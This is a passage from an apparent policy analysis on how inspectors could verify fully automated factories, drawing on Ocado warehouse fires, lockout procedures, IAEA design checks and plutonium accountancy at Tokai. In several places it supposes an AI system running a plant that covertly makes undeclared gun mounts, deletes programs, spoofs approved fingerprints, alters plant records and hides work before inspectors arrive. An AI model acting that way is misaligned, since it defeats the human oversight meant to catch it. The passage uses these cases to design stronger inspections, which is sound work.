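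Gray lists "some safety infrastructure" among the things a designer can scale back, along with restrooms and parking lots. If that includes exits, the building is easier to seal and has fewer doors through which goods could leave, which helps inspectors. But nobody should go so far inside that they couldn't get out in smoke, so if a long hall has a door at only one end, the far end may be off limits.

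Machines that report over a network don't need screens, labels or buttons. Without them, an inspector has to read the machines' condition on the operator's tablet, which displays whatever the operator's software sends. If there is no stop button, the inspector also depends on that software to stop a machine in an emergency.

### Warehouses with too little oxygen to burn

Some automated warehouses keep oxygen low to prevent fires. *Fire Prevention through Oxygen Reduction* (2021), from the German warehouse equipment supplier KION, describes a system that feeds nitrogen into a sealed building until the oxygen falls from about 20.9% to just below 15%, a level at which cardboard no longer catches fire. This suits very tall warehouses, where it is hard to supply sprinklers with enough water, and freezers, where the pipes can freeze. NZ Manufacturer (2025) reports more than 500 installations worldwide,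 including in data centers, museums and cold stores.

People can still go in, within limits. At 15% oxygen, a breath contains about as much oxygen as on a 3,000-meter mountain. The German accident insurers' association sets out precautions in DGUV's *Working in oxygen-reduced atmospheres* (2013):

| Oxygen in the air | What a person needs to enter |
|---|---|
| 17% to just under 20.9% | Training |
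| 15% to just under 17% | Medical examination and instruction; a 30-minute break outside after four hours |
| 13% to just under 15% | The same, with the break after two hours |
| Below 13% | An individual risk assessment and breathing apparatus |

Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, is more cautious about the middle of this range. Its *A health risk assessment of working in hypoxic atmospheres* finds that oxygen levels above 15% are safe for most healthy, fit people, but that there is too little evidence to write guidelines for working at 12–15% without extra oxygen. According to HSE's *Reduced oxygen environments (hypoxic environments)*, these rooms also count as confined spaces, so employers may have to restrict entry and monitor the health of anyone who goes in.

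These rules could easily defeat a surprise inspection. A right to enter on two hours' notice is of little use if the inspector first needs a medical examination, so an inspectorate should have its staff examined and trained in advance. The inspectorate also couldn't keep a resident inspector in such a room, because DGUV forbids permanent workstations there. An operator who wanted to delay a visit could say that the oxygen was too low. The German guidance requires a reading at least every ten minutes and a year's worth of records, which would help inspectors check that claim, but the operator's system keeps those records, so inspectors should bring their own oxygen meters.

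### The fires at Andover and Erith

Hampshire's firefighters had the right to enter Ocado's Andover warehouse when it caught fire on February 5, 2019, but they couldn't reach the fire. It began at 1:41 a.m. The BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault* reports that a faulty charging unit set fire to the plastic lid of a robot. The automatic detection system failed to detect it, and an engineer saw the flames at 2:15. Ocado's staff tried to put the fire out themselves and turned the sprinklers off for five minutes, during which the fire grew significantly. They called the fire service about an hour after the fire started.

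By then the fire was deep inside a grid packed with fuel, in a place that Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority called "impossible to access". Crews tried an ultra-high-pressure water lance, compressed-air foam and ordinary hoses. The authority's *Presentation* (2019) adds that they used fans to control the smoke and considered using large amounts of carbon dioxide. Several hundred firefighters and support staff worked there over four days, and six other fire services helped. The building was a total loss. On February 8, Hampshire & Isle of Wight Fire and Rescue Service's *Latest update on the Ocado warehouse fire in Andover* (2019) announced that the incident was over and Ocado had the site back.

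The lack of access was only part of the problem, since an earlier call might have saved the building. A person also spotted what the automatic system had missed. With nobody on site, the fire would presumably have burned unnoticed until the sprinklers came on at 2:26.

Ocado's warehouse in Erith, in southeast London, caught fire on July 16, 2021, after three robots collided. Around 800 staff had left before the firefighters arrived, so a robotic warehouse can still have hundreds of people inside. According to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021), fifteen engines and around 100 firefighters took more than thirteen hours to bring the "deep seated" fire under control, from the call at 12:42 p.m. until 2:17 the next morning. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) put the damage at less than 1% of the grid and credited the sprinklers, the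 evacuation and changes made after a safety review in 2019. The site was operating again on July 18.

Neither fire involved AI misbehavior, but the lesson for inspectors is that a building's layout can keep people out. The robots at Andover could normally fetch items from the grid, but once they stopped, hundreds of people with heavy equipment could not reach the middle of it.

### Locking the machines off

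Factories already have a procedure, called lockout/tagout in the US, for entering a dangerous machine safely. It covers inspections as well as repairs if the machine could start up and hurt someone. The *LOTO Tutorial* from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, sets out the steps for machinery. In a sealed or low-oxygen hall, inspectors would also have to test the air.

1. Work out what could hurt someone. Besides electricity, this includes compressed air, hydraulic pressure, heat and raised parts that could fall.
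2. Shut the machine down in the normal way.
3. Cut it off from its energy at a breaker, disconnect switch or valve. A push button doesn't count, because it only acts on the control circuit. For the same reason, a stop command from the plant's software wouldn't count either.
4. Lock the breaker or valve in the off position. When a group goes in, each authorized person adds a personal lock, which normally only that person may remove.
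5. Release whatever energy is left, for example by bleeding the air lines and lowering raised arms.
6. Prove that the machine is dead by trying to start it and testing the circuit.
7. Test the air for oxygen, then for flammable and toxic gases, and keep the meter running inside.
8. Enter, with someone outside who stays in contact and can call for rescue.
9. Before restarting, collect the tools, check that the machine is intact and make sure everyone is clear. Then each person removes their own lock, and someone warns the staff before the power comes back on.

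Lockout suits an AI-run plant well, because a padlocked breaker stays off no matter what the software does. Inspectors should attach their own locks and watch the test that confirms the machine is de-energized. OSHA already holds that authorized employees in a group lockout must have the opportunity to verify the isolation for themselves.

Mobile robots are harder to lock off because they carry their own batteries. Someone has to park them behind a barrier or take the batteries out, and then count them. Even the count may be uncertain. Hampshire's July report on Andover put the number of robots at over 500, and its September report put it at over 1,000. The discrepancy made no practical difference to the review, but nobody should enter a hall where a few robots are missing from the list.

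### Stopped lines and running lines

Once a hall is locked off, inspectors can open covers, count tools and look for parts that don't belong to the declared product, but they can't see how fast the line runs, which parts go to which machine or what the robots do with them. Stopping a line safely also takes time, so an operator with something to hide could finish an undeclared batch first and blame the delay on the safety procedure.

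American poultry inspectors work beside a running line. Federal rules still require them to examine poultry bird by bird, according to eCFR's *Post Mortem Inspection; Disposition of Carcasses and Parts*. Under the system that the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS, 2014) introduced, plants must give each inspector on the line at least four feet of floor beside the conveyor, a platform that moves up and down by 14 inches, a switch to stop the line and a buzzer to call for help. The line can carry up to 140 chickens a minute, which leaves under half a second for each, and the inspector in charge can order the plant to slow it down.

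FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026) proposed raising the limit to 175 chickens per minute, partly because plants already running at up to that speed did not have significantly more salmonella. It also proposed defining the maximum speed as the fastest at which an inspector can do the job effectively. An agreement on automated factories could use the same definition, though the proposed limit allows about a third of a second per chicken, which seems too short for an effective inspection.

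A plant that makes one phone a second is slow by that standard. But inspectors can see many problems with a chicken from the outside, while a phone with a hidden function looks like every other phone. Watching a running line would help inspectors most in finding undeclared products and capacity.

Inspectors can also combine the two approaches. OSHA's procedure lets workers restore power temporarily for a test, provided they first clear away their tools, get everyone out of the area and remove the locks. Inspectors could examine the stopped line, withdraw to a safe place, watch it make a batch, lock it off again and compare the batch with the declaration. They would learn what the line does with the program currently loaded, but not what it made the night before, because an operator who knew they were watching could load an innocent program.

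### Ways to keep a plant open to inspectors

The simplest option is to build inspection corridors and windows. In a hall the size of one Andover grid, a lengthwise corridor 1.2 meters wide would take up 1.5% of the floor. People could use it without stopping the machines. It would work well between rows of machines but badly in a dense store, where an inspector would see only the outermost goods. The operator would also know what was visible from the corridor and could keep anything it didn't want inspectors to see out of view.

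Regulators can be specific about such features. The poultry rules require a clipboard holder. The equivalent rule for cattle and pigs, reproduced in LegalFix's *Other facilities and conditions to be provided by the establishment*, requires a mirror at some pig inspection stations so that inspectors can see the back of the carcass. It also provides for locked rooms to hold suspect meat, with keys that stay with the inspectors at all times. A similar room would be useful in an automated factory, where inspectors may want to set aside a few products or a robot's controller until a specialist can examine them.

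Another option is to divide the plant into zones, each with its own breakers and barriers, so that inspectors can lock off one while the others run. The eleven phone production lines at Xiaomi's Changping plant would be natural zones if their power and conveyors are separate. However, an operator could move parts, or the whole undeclared job, into a zone that was still running, so inspectors would need to watch or seal every crossing between zones.

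Where people can't go, inspectors could send a robot. *A Robot for Nondestructive Assay of Holdup Deposits in Gaseous Diffusion Piping* (2019) describes one that crawls through the pipes of a former uranium enrichment plant with a radiation detector, measuring the uranium left inside. It fits pipes 30 and 42 inches across, and travels 10 feet a minute in the smaller size and 6 in the larger. Without it, workers have to measure from outside the pipes, high above the floor, and the pipe walls absorb some of the radiation. The robot is meant to help the US Department of Energy clean up old plants, and the department had no reason to falsify the robot's readings.

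An inspection robot in a factory would have to belong to the inspectors and stay under their control. If it used the plant's network, maps or charging points, the system under inspection could learn where the robot was going and perhaps influence what it reported. Connecting the robot by cable to the inspectors' own console would be clumsy but safer. The robot wouldn't need light or oxygen, but it would still need a gap to fit through and might need the surrounding machines to stop. Its sensors would limit what it could detect, and the operator would worry, with some reason, about what else it was recording.

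Operators could also bring equipment out. Inspectors would pick a few robots, tool heads or storage crates at random and examine them on a bench outside the hall. This causes little downtime if the plant has spares, and inspectors can look more closely than they could from a corridor. But large machines can't be moved, and inspectors can't tell from a part on a bench what it was connected to. Someone also has to follow each item from its place in the hall to the bench, or the operator could swap it on the way.

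For a new plant, separate zones with a fenced walkway through each seem the best value, with robots for the places a walkway can't reach. Adding the zones and walkways later would mean moving machines. In SupplyChainBrain's *Factories Minus People*, Vijay Narayan of the consultancy Cognizant expects many future dark facilities to be new buildings. The best time to require these features is therefore before construction.

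### What it costs to stop a line

Suppose a plant really does make one phone a second, day and night, on eleven equal lines. Inspectors need eight hours inside, and the plant needs another two to stop and restart. If all the lines stop, the plant loses 36,000 phones, or about $1.1 million in profit, assuming $30 per phone. Two such visits a year would reduce annual output by about 0.2%.

Stopping one line for the same ten hours would mean making about 3,300 fewer phones, at a cost of about $98,000. But if one line is doing undeclared work, inspectors who visit a single line have only a one-in-eleven chance of picking it. Visiting all eleven in turn would cost as much as a full stop, and the operator could move the work to a line already inspected. Choosing a line at random each time, including lines visited before, would be better, but it saves money only if the penalty is severe enough for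 a one-in-eleven chance to deter the operator. A full stop, however, requires enough inspectors to cover all eleven lines in one day.

The real Changping plant would lose less. At SlashGear's average of one phone every 3.15 seconds, it would make about 11,400 phones in ten hours, or $340,000 at the same assumed profit. Some of that might not be lost. Yicai Global's *Xiaomi Starts Mass Producing Phones at New USD330 Million Smart Factory* gives the plant's output as 10 million phones a year and up to 30,000 a day. At the daily maximum, the plant would reach the annual figure in 333 days, which leaves about a month for stoppages.

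Inspectors could therefore come during planned maintenance and cost the company very little, but the operator would know the dates. A reasonable compromise would be to give inspectors the maintenance schedule, let them arrive unannounced at any stop they chose, and let them order a few extra stops each year. This wouldn't work everywhere. A glass furnace, for example, runs continuously for years, and letting it go cold can ruin it.

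### Places that keep people out for good reasons

A building may be closed to people for legitimate reasons. Human workers can contaminate the silicon wafers that become computer chips, some processes are too hot for anyone to stand near, and others involve radiation. Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with radiation, including at an automated plant that makes plutonium fuel. Where people would be unsafe, they install item counters and radiation detectors that work unattended. Design guidance for nuclear plants also takes inspectors' needs into account from the start. A rule that every factory must have walkways and normal air would make some products worse and some workplaces more dangerous, with little gain in oversight.

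Maintenance also keeps many automated buildings accessible. Narayan expects American manufacturers to mix people and robots for another eight to ten years, and the SupplyChainBrain article describes people who come in to repair machines. People sometimes have to enter even high-bay warehouses, and a fire protection guideline for these buildings from VDI, the German engineers' association, has one heading on preventing unauthorized entry and another on safety measures for when someone has to go in. In the United States, new machines have had to be built so that their energy supply can be locked off since 1990.

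This is a good argument against expecting sealed factories everywhere within a few years, but it is less reassuring about any particular hall. Technicians need to reach machines that break, perhaps after a crane has lifted them out, but an inspector may also need to reach machines that never break. Access for repairs will also shrink as robots take over more of the repair work.

Before a visit, inspectors should ask the operator how it would fix a machine that failed in the middle of the hall. If a technician would walk in, an inspector can use the same route. If a robot would carry the machine out, inspectors can ask to examine machines outside. Some operators might leave the machine broken, as the owner of a data center in orbit or on the seabed might have to. Inspectors would then have to do most of their checks before the site was closed up.

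## Checking the building against its declared design

Once inspectors can get around a plant safely, they can compare it with the design its operator declared. The IAEA calls this design information verification and uses it as one of its main ways to look for undeclared production at declared sites. The method depends on a plant's design limiting what the plant can do, which is largely true of nuclear plants but much less true of a hall full of general-purpose robots.

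### From the questionnaire to the finished plant

The process starts with a form called the design information questionnaire. The operator fills it in, and the state passes it on to the IAEA. Durst, Metcalf and colleagues (2009), in *Report of the Workshop on Nuclear Facility Design Information Examination and Verification*, list four kinds of content:

1. What the facility is, including its purpose, capacity and location.
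2. Its layout, and the form, location and flow of the nuclear material inside.
3. The features that help inspectors to account for the material, contain it and watch it.
4. The operator's procedures for keeping track of the material, and the areas for which it will draw up separate balances.

Since 1992, states have had to send a preliminary version of a plant's design as soon as they decide to build it. According to *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009), the deadline was previously six months before start-up, by which time the plant was already standing.

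Inspectors first check that the form and drawings are complete and consistent, and list the essential equipment, meaning whatever the plant needs for its declared work. Then they visit the plant. At Rokkasho in northern Japan, where a company was building a plant to separate plutonium and uranium from spent reactor fuel, inspectors began in the mid-1990s with drawings at the company's Tokyo office, which were stored on a computer under Japanese and IAEA seals. After construction began in 1996, they checked how deep the excavations went, because many of the buildings would have as many as four basement levels. They came about every three months at first, and monthly once workers were installing pipes and vessels.

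Inspectors also measure the building and walk through it with the plans. According to Durst and colleagues, they pay particular attention to doorways, pipe trenches, basements and upper decks, where an operator could extend the process without declaring it. They can't check everything, so at Rokkasho they checked the most important features completely and random samples of the rest.

A plant can also match its drawings and still not work as intended. Rokkasho's operator built an exact copy of the tank that measures dissolved fuel, to study before installing the real one. During commissioning, inspectors still found that air was collecting under protective sheaths in the real tank and distorting the pressure readings, a fault they would have missed if they had only compared the tank with its blueprint. The operator had to cut the sheaths away at great cost.

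After start-up, the IAEA repeats the check at least once a year, usually during the annual stocktaking, and whenever the operator makes a relevant change. Each repeat visit covers only part of the plant.

### Seeing pipes and rooms before the walls close

Inspectors watch as builders pour foundations, walls and ceilings, because concrete can hide pipes, and they trace important pipes from end to end while they can still see them. IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants* also recommends letting inspectors into process cells, the shielded rooms that hold radioactive equipment, before the operator closes the cells permanently. At Rokkasho, inspectors rechecked a random selection of cells just before they were closed. Seals on the entrances can then show whether anyone has gone back in.

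The tools for looking through a finished wall are much weaker. Ground-penetrating radar has found buried drums and tanks at old American nuclear sites, but the IAEA's early unit was heavy, and its images were often hard to interpret. American researchers have combined a laser scanner with a gamma-ray camera. In a laboratory, the combined system found a hidden radioactive source one meter long, which stood in for a pipe. Each measurement takes between half an hour and several hours. The system wouldn't help in a robot factory, because a hidden conveyor gives off no radiation.

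Inspectors can find some hidden rooms by comparing a building's outside measurements with its inside ones. If a hall is 120 meters long on the outside, and the rooms and walls along its length add up to 114 meters, the operator has to explain the other 6 meters. This method won't reveal an undeclared basement, so inspectors also need to see the excavation.

Hidden rooms would be harder to spot in a building that runs without people. A secret workshop for people needs a door, a corridor, air and probably a toilet, while one for robots needs only power and a hatch big enough for a cart of parts, which a storage rack could cover. The IAEA generally ignores wall openings too small for a person or an item of nuclear material to pass through. Factory inspectors would have to decide what the smallest part worth hiding is, and look for openings big enough for it.

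Many fully automated plants are already running, so inspectors can no longer watch them being built. Inspectors could instead ask the builders for photographs, concrete invoices and their copies of the drawings. These records would be especially useful if the company suspected its own AI system, because that system could have altered the plant's files but probably not a contractor's.

### What a laser scan can show

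At Rokkasho, inspectors relied on tape measures, Polaroid cameras and sketch pads until 2002, when they began using a three-dimensional laser scanner that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had adapted for design checks. The scanner sweeps a beam around the room and measures the distance to each surface it hits. On a later visit, inspectors scan the room again, and software colors in whatever has changed. ESARDA's *3D Laser-Based Scene Change Detection for Basic Technical Characteristics / Design Information Verification* (2010), a technical sheet from the European safeguards research association, presents this method as a way to find minute changes in complicated industrial rooms.

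Durst and colleagues report that a scan usually takes less than five minutes, reaches 50 to 80 meters and measures dimensions to about a millimeter. The software detects changes of a centimeter or less. These figures are for scanner models from 2003 and 2008. *A Decade of 3D Laser Scanning for Design Information Verification* reports that inspectors have scanned new tunnel sections after excavation since 2014 at Onkalo, a disposal site for spent nuclear fuel in Finland, and that they add each section to a 3D model and use mobile scanners for repeat checks.

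*Design Information Verification for Nuclear Safeguards* (Bean, Metcalf and Durst, 2009) points out that a scan shows only what an inspector could already see. The beam can't pass through a wall or into a closed vessel, and in a crowded room one pipe hides another, so inspectors have to scan from several corners and merge the results. At Rokkasho, merging took longer than expected, and scaffolding and tarpaulins often blocked the view. Inspectors also had to compare the scans with engineering drawings, which many had not been trained to read.

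A robot hall would add another difficulty because its arms stop in different positions and pallets move all day, so the software would highlight much of the room as changed. Before each scan, the operator would have to park every arm in the same position and clear the floor.

Scans also record trade secrets. At Rokkasho, the operator and the Japanese authorities made sure that no inspector took a hard disk of scans back to Vienna, so the inspectors compared the scans in their office at the plant. Keeping scans on site would be risky if an AI system ran the facility and could reach the files. Inspectors could guard against this by taking home only a digital fingerprint of each scan, a short code that reveals nothing about the room but would no longer match the file if anyone altered it.

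### Safeguards by design at Tokai and Rokkasho

*Basic Principles of Safeguards by Design* (Whitlock, 2024) describes safeguards by design as taking international safeguards into account when designing or modifying a nuclear facility or process. The approach is voluntary and adds no legal duties. Architects who follow it leave space and power for inspectors' instruments, run data cables, provide places to attach seals, keep pipes visible, and limit the number of wall openings. The IAEA's guide to uranium conversion plants lists features that are difficult and expensive to add later, such as a flow meter on a stream of dangerous chemicals or a way to weigh a large vessel.

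Inspectors got involved early at one Japanese plant and too late at an older one, at Tokai. The Tokai plant opened in the late 1970s and could process about 100 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Ehinger and Johnson report that the IAEA had little or no say in its early design, and that the first safeguards equipment added to it was unusable or inadequate. An improvement plan that began in 1987 listed 28 needs and ran for about ten years, but some gaps remained. The IAEA wanted a system that would take samples without an inspector present, but concluded that fitting one would be too intrusive and expensive. Ehinger and Johnson call it "nearly impossible" to install data lines in a finished plant.

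Rokkasho has eight times the capacity, and the IAEA started work on its safeguards in 1987, nine years before construction. More than 50 experts from five countries and two international bodies spent several years working out how to safeguard such a large plant. The resulting safeguards included over 50 measuring and monitoring systems, about 70 surveillance cameras and an on-site laboratory for inspectors.

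Even there, an early start wasn't enough, because the operator's contracts made design changes very difficult and the IAEA didn't yet know exactly what it needed. Most of the monitoring systems arrived with little or no protection against tampering, and adding it later raised their cost significantly. An inspectorate for automated factories should therefore have its requirements ready before architects start drawing.

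Inspectors would also have to work much faster than the IAEA, which spent about ten years checking the design of Rokkasho. If the world had 5,000 lights-out plants and built another 5,000 in a year, monthly visits to the new plants during construction would total 60,000, about twenty times as many as the IAEA makes each year for all purposes. Inspectors could manage this only if many plants shared a standard design, which would let them check the first plant thoroughly and spot-check the copies.

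### Changing the product without changing the building

The shielded cells, tanks and pipes of a plutonium separation plant are little use for anything but nuclear chemistry. A machining center, by contrast, can switch from pump housings to weapon parts within a day, and a laser scan of the hall would not detect the change because the walls, machines and cables stay in place.

Nuclear inspectors have faced milder forms of this problem. The operator of a reprocessing plant could adjust the chemistry to separate neptunium or americium as well as plutonium. To detect this, inspectors check the process as well as the building. The operator declares where those elements should go and in what proportions, and inspectors occasionally test random samples.

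A closer precedent comes from Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Iran had declared how it would connect two cascades there, each a group of 166 centrifuges that enrich uranium in stages. One cascade had modified pipework that made it easier to rearrange. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), inspectors made an unannounced visit on January 16, 2023, and later that day Iran switched the cascades to a substantially different arrangement. Inspectors discovered the change on another unannounced visit on January 21. The cascades were still taking in and producing uranium at the declared enrichment levels, but the IAEA held that Iran had broken its obligation to report changes in operating mode before making them.

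An agreement on factories could copy that rule. But the rule did not stop Iran from making an undeclared change to how the cascades at Fordow were connected, and the change went unseen for five days even though the plant was closely watched. Inspectors at Fordow could see the change by looking at the connections, but looking at a robot would not show whether it had run a different program before returning to its declared one.

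### What the operator would declare instead

For a flexible factory, the declaration would have to cover what the machines are set up to do. The checks below extend nuclear inspection practice to factories, and there is no public record of an inspectorate trying them on a fully automated plant.

| What the operator declares | How inspectors could check it | What could defeat the check |
|---|---|---|
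| Tooling, such as molds, grippers and the fixtures that hold parts in place | Count the tools against a list and measure a random sample | The plant makes a tool when it needs one and scraps it afterwards |
| Robot programs | Read them from the controllers and compare their fingerprints with an approved set | The robots follow new instructions without needing a new program |
| Permitted products | Arrive at random and compare what is on the line with drawings and a reference sample | The line switches back before inspectors reach it |
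| Maximum capacity | Time the slowest station and multiply by the hours it can run | The operator slows the line down during the test |

Molds are the most informative tools, because the hollow inside a mold has the shape of the part. An inspector can learn very little from a general-purpose gripper. Tool lists would therefore work best in plants that mold or stamp their parts, and worst in those with machining centers or 3D printers that can make new fixtures on the spot.

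A fingerprint can prove that a program is the one inspectors approved, but not that the program is harmless. Before inspectors approve a program, someone independent would have to study it and watch the robot run it. Inspectors would also need to read the controller's memory with their own device, since a compromised controller could send the approved fingerprint while running a different program. Programs also change for legitimate reasons. Xiaomi's platform, for example, adjusts its glue pumps to the weather, so an agreement would have to separate the fixed program from settings that may vary within declared limits.

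Robots that run on a general AI model could make this check almost worthless. If such a robot can assemble anything someone describes to it, the model and its fingerprint stay the same whatever the robot builds. Inspectors would have to check the robot's instructions instead, using logs that the plant's own software keeps. An agreement could require certain plants to use only fixed, approved programs, but owners would lose much of the flexibility they paid for.

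Some factories change products every week and could not stay in business if they had to wait for approval each time. A method used in nuclear inspections might suit them. The operator of a nuclear facility sends frequent declarations, typically daily, to a mailbox that the IAEA controls, and inspectors make random visits to compare the declarations with what is on site. A factory could declare each shift's products in the same way before the shift began.

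The capacity check shows how much undeclared production a plant has room for, though not what the plant actually makes. An operator could hide spare capacity by slowing the line, so inspectors could compare the line's speed with the machine maker's specifications or with the same model of machine in another factory.

### A robot-arm plant with a second product

Suppose a plant declares a single product, an industrial robot arm with six joints. Its slowest station needs 12 minutes per arm, so the plant can make at most 120 a day, and the operator honestly declares that maximum. The plant has orders for only 100 a day, which leaves four hours free. The AI system that schedules production starts using those hours to make motorized gun mounts, which have two joints and use the same motors and gearboxes. If each mount takes 4 minutes at the slowest station, the plant can make 60 a day in the free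 hours, or more than 20,000 a year, without new machines or building work.

Inspectors who measured the halls and counted the machines would find nothing wrong. A laser scan would reveal a discrepancy only if a new fixture or rack was in view. The capacity check would reveal the four spare hours, but many legitimate factories have spare capacity.

The tool count might do better, since the mounts probably need a fixture that the arms don't, but the fixture would have to still be in the store and inspectors would have to recognize it among hundreds of similar ones. Reading the controllers would reveal the program for the mounts if it was still loaded, but not if the AI system had deleted it or the robots ran on a general model. Parts accounting would have a better chance, because the mounts use 120 motors a day on top of the 600 that go into the arms.

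Random visits could catch the work in progress. Making the mounts takes four hours out of every 24, so an inspector who arrives at a random moment has a one-in-six chance of seeing it happen. Over ten independent visits, the chance of seeing it at least once rises to about 84%. But inspectors have to be able to visit at any hour, or the AI system will make the mounts at night. The visits also have to be irregular enough that inspectors could return the next day, because Iran made its change at Fordow just after inspectors had left.

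Success then depends on how quickly inspectors can get from the gate to the line. If they need half an hour to sign in and put on safety gear, and the robots can clear away the mounts in ten minutes, the inspectors have almost no chance of finding the mounts on the line. A stop switch at the gate would help if it cut power to the robots and carts directly, without going through the plant's software. Half-finished mounts would then still be on the line when the inspectors got there. A sudden stop could make a machine drop a load or ruin a part, so engineers would have to design the machines to stop safely when they lose power.

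## Accounting for what goes in and what comes out

An operator can load an innocent program before inspectors arrive, but making an undeclared product still requires materials. The gun mounts in the robot-arm example would use nearly 44,000 motors a year. If inspectors know how many motors entered the plant, how many left inside declared arms and how many are still on the shelves, they can tell whether any are missing without seeing a gun mount. This method is called material accountancy, and nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with how well it works.

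### How much must be missing to matter

Nuclear inspectors work to a detection goal with three parts: how much material must be missing to matter, how soon they should notice, and how likely they should be to notice. For plutonium, the amount is 8 kg, which the IAEA calls a significant quantity. Its safeguards glossary defines the term as roughly the amount with which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg because it makes different assumptions about the adversary, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*.

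The time limit depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon parts. The table combines the glossary's estimates with the IAEA's usual deadlines, as given by Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*

| Material | Amount that matters | Time to make weapon parts | Deadline for noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium in powder or fresh fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
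| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Inspectors' deadline for noticing missing powder is not strict, because a state that had prepared everything else could finish the parts a week or more before that deadline.

In the 1970s, an IAEA advisory group recommended that inspectors have a 90–95% chance of detecting such a loss, with a false alarm rate of 5%. Inspectors who react to smaller discrepancies will catch more diversions but also accuse more honest operators. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks inspectors should accept more false alarms, as airline passengers have done at security checks since 2001.

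There are no agreed goals of this kind for robots. A few dozen armed robots might be enough for a terrorist attack, while an AI system would need far more robots to do without human workers. The deadline would have to be short, because a finished robot needs no conversion and an operator can load new software in minutes.

### Why some material is always unaccounted for

At the end of each accounting period, usually a year, the operator stops the plant and measures what is there. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is then:

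MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 950 kg and has 242 kg left, 8 kg is unaccounted for. The gap may come from measurement error rather than theft, because all four figures are measured and their errors carry over into the result. In some years these errors make the result negative.

Suppose the overall error on 1,000 kg has a standard deviation of 1%, or 10 kg. To keep false alarms to 5%, inspectors can react only when at least 16.5 kg seems to be missing, which is 1.645 standard deviations. But an operator who took exactly 16.5 kg would have an even chance of escaping detection, because errors are as likely to shrink the apparent loss as to enlarge it. For a 95% chance of detection, the true loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger, or about 33 kg in all, which is four times the 8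 kg goal. An operator who took only 8 kg would set off the alarm about one time in five.

The detection threshold rises with the size of the plant. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated it for the separation plant Japan was planning at Rokkasho. With a 1% error, inspectors could be confident of detecting only losses above 246 kg a year, enough for 30 bombs. Lyman found that in 2001 the IAEA still expected a 1% error at such plants.

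Inspectors can lower the threshold by calculating the balance more often, since 1% of a week's plutonium is much less than 1% of a year's. But emptying and measuring a large plant takes about a week, so weekly balances depend on estimates of what is inside the running machines. Weekly balances are also better at revealing a sudden theft than a slow one, because an operator can take a little each week and let it pass as measurement error. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF" in its glossary. A 1981 study published by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, found that inspectors would miss their goals for detecting slow diversion at a medium-sized plant making plutonium fuel unless the plant's designers added features to help them.

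### The automated plutonium plant at Tokai

Japan began building such a plant, the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility (PFPF), the following year at Tokai, northeast of Tokyo. It is probably the closest precedent for inspecting an automated factory. Its operator, the Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation (PNC), fully automated it to reduce workers' exposure to radiation, as Nakano, Ohtani and colleagues (1989) explain in *An Introduction of Automated MOX Facility, PFPF*. PNC finished installing the equipment in 1987 and started making reactor fuel in November 1988. The machines turned a powder of plutonium and uranium oxides into pellets inside gloveboxes, which are sealed cabinets with gloves built into the walls so that technicians can reach in.

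PNC automated the bookkeeping too. According to *Material Accountancy System at a New Automated Mixed-Oxide Facility*, instruments measured each container of powder as it moved between a glovebox and storage, and a computer updated the accounts in real time. In normal operation, nobody needed direct access to the plutonium.

Soon after start-up, PNC and the inspectors noticed that less plutonium was coming out of the gloveboxes than had gone in. Powder was clinging to the machines and settling in cracks and corners. Nuclear engineers call this residue hold-up. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy* reported in May 1994 that the designers had expected about 1.5 kg in each of the 17 gloveboxes. Three of them held about 43 kg in total, and the other 14 held about 30 kg. An inspection in 1990 had found about 20 kg in all the gloveboxes, so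 the amount had more than tripled in four years, even though PNC cleaned them twice a year.

Because inspectors could not simply weigh this powder, PNC and the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos built an instrument that counted the neutrons coming from a whole glovebox and estimated the plutonium inside. Wenz, Russo and colleagues (1991), in *Portable Gamma-Ray Holdup and Attributes Measurements of High- and Variable-Burnup Plutonium*, put its error at about 10% and checked its measurements with handheld gamma-ray detectors, whose results were 17% higher on average and varied a good deal from box to box. Lyman gives the neutron instrument's overall error as about 15%. On 69 kg, that is about 10 kg, so more than a bomb's worth could have been missing without the instrument detecting it.

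The IAEA wanted PNC to cut the gloveboxes open, remove the powder and analyze it in a laboratory, but PNC resisted. On May 9, 1994, the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the discrepancy public and called for the plant to close until "the integrity of safeguards is restored" (quoted in The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium*).

### Whether safeguards had failed

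The institute argued that the IAEA could not conclude, with the confidence its own goals required, that no plutonium had left the plant. *Communication Dated 3 June 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (IAEA, 1994), a North Korean complaint that the agency circulated, quotes the institute's letter to the US secretary of state. North Korea was then under pressure over its own plutonium and accused the agency of a double standard.

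Japanese officials denied that anything was missing. "It is there," the foreign ministry's press secretary told reporters, and other officials said the IAEA had known about the hold-up all along. According to the North Korean complaint, the IAEA said the same and added that the plutonium remained under safeguards. Even Jinzaburo Takagi, a physicist and leading critic of Japan's nuclear program, doubted that any of it had been diverted.

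There is still no evidence that it was. But on the narrower question of whether safeguards were working, the institute had the better argument. Inspectors are supposed to detect the loss of 8 kg within a month, and at Tokai they spent years unable to rule out such a loss. They knew about the problem and had asked for the right remedy, but they had no way to make PNC act until the story reached the newspapers. (Lyman, whose account is the fullest, had himself worked for the institute.)

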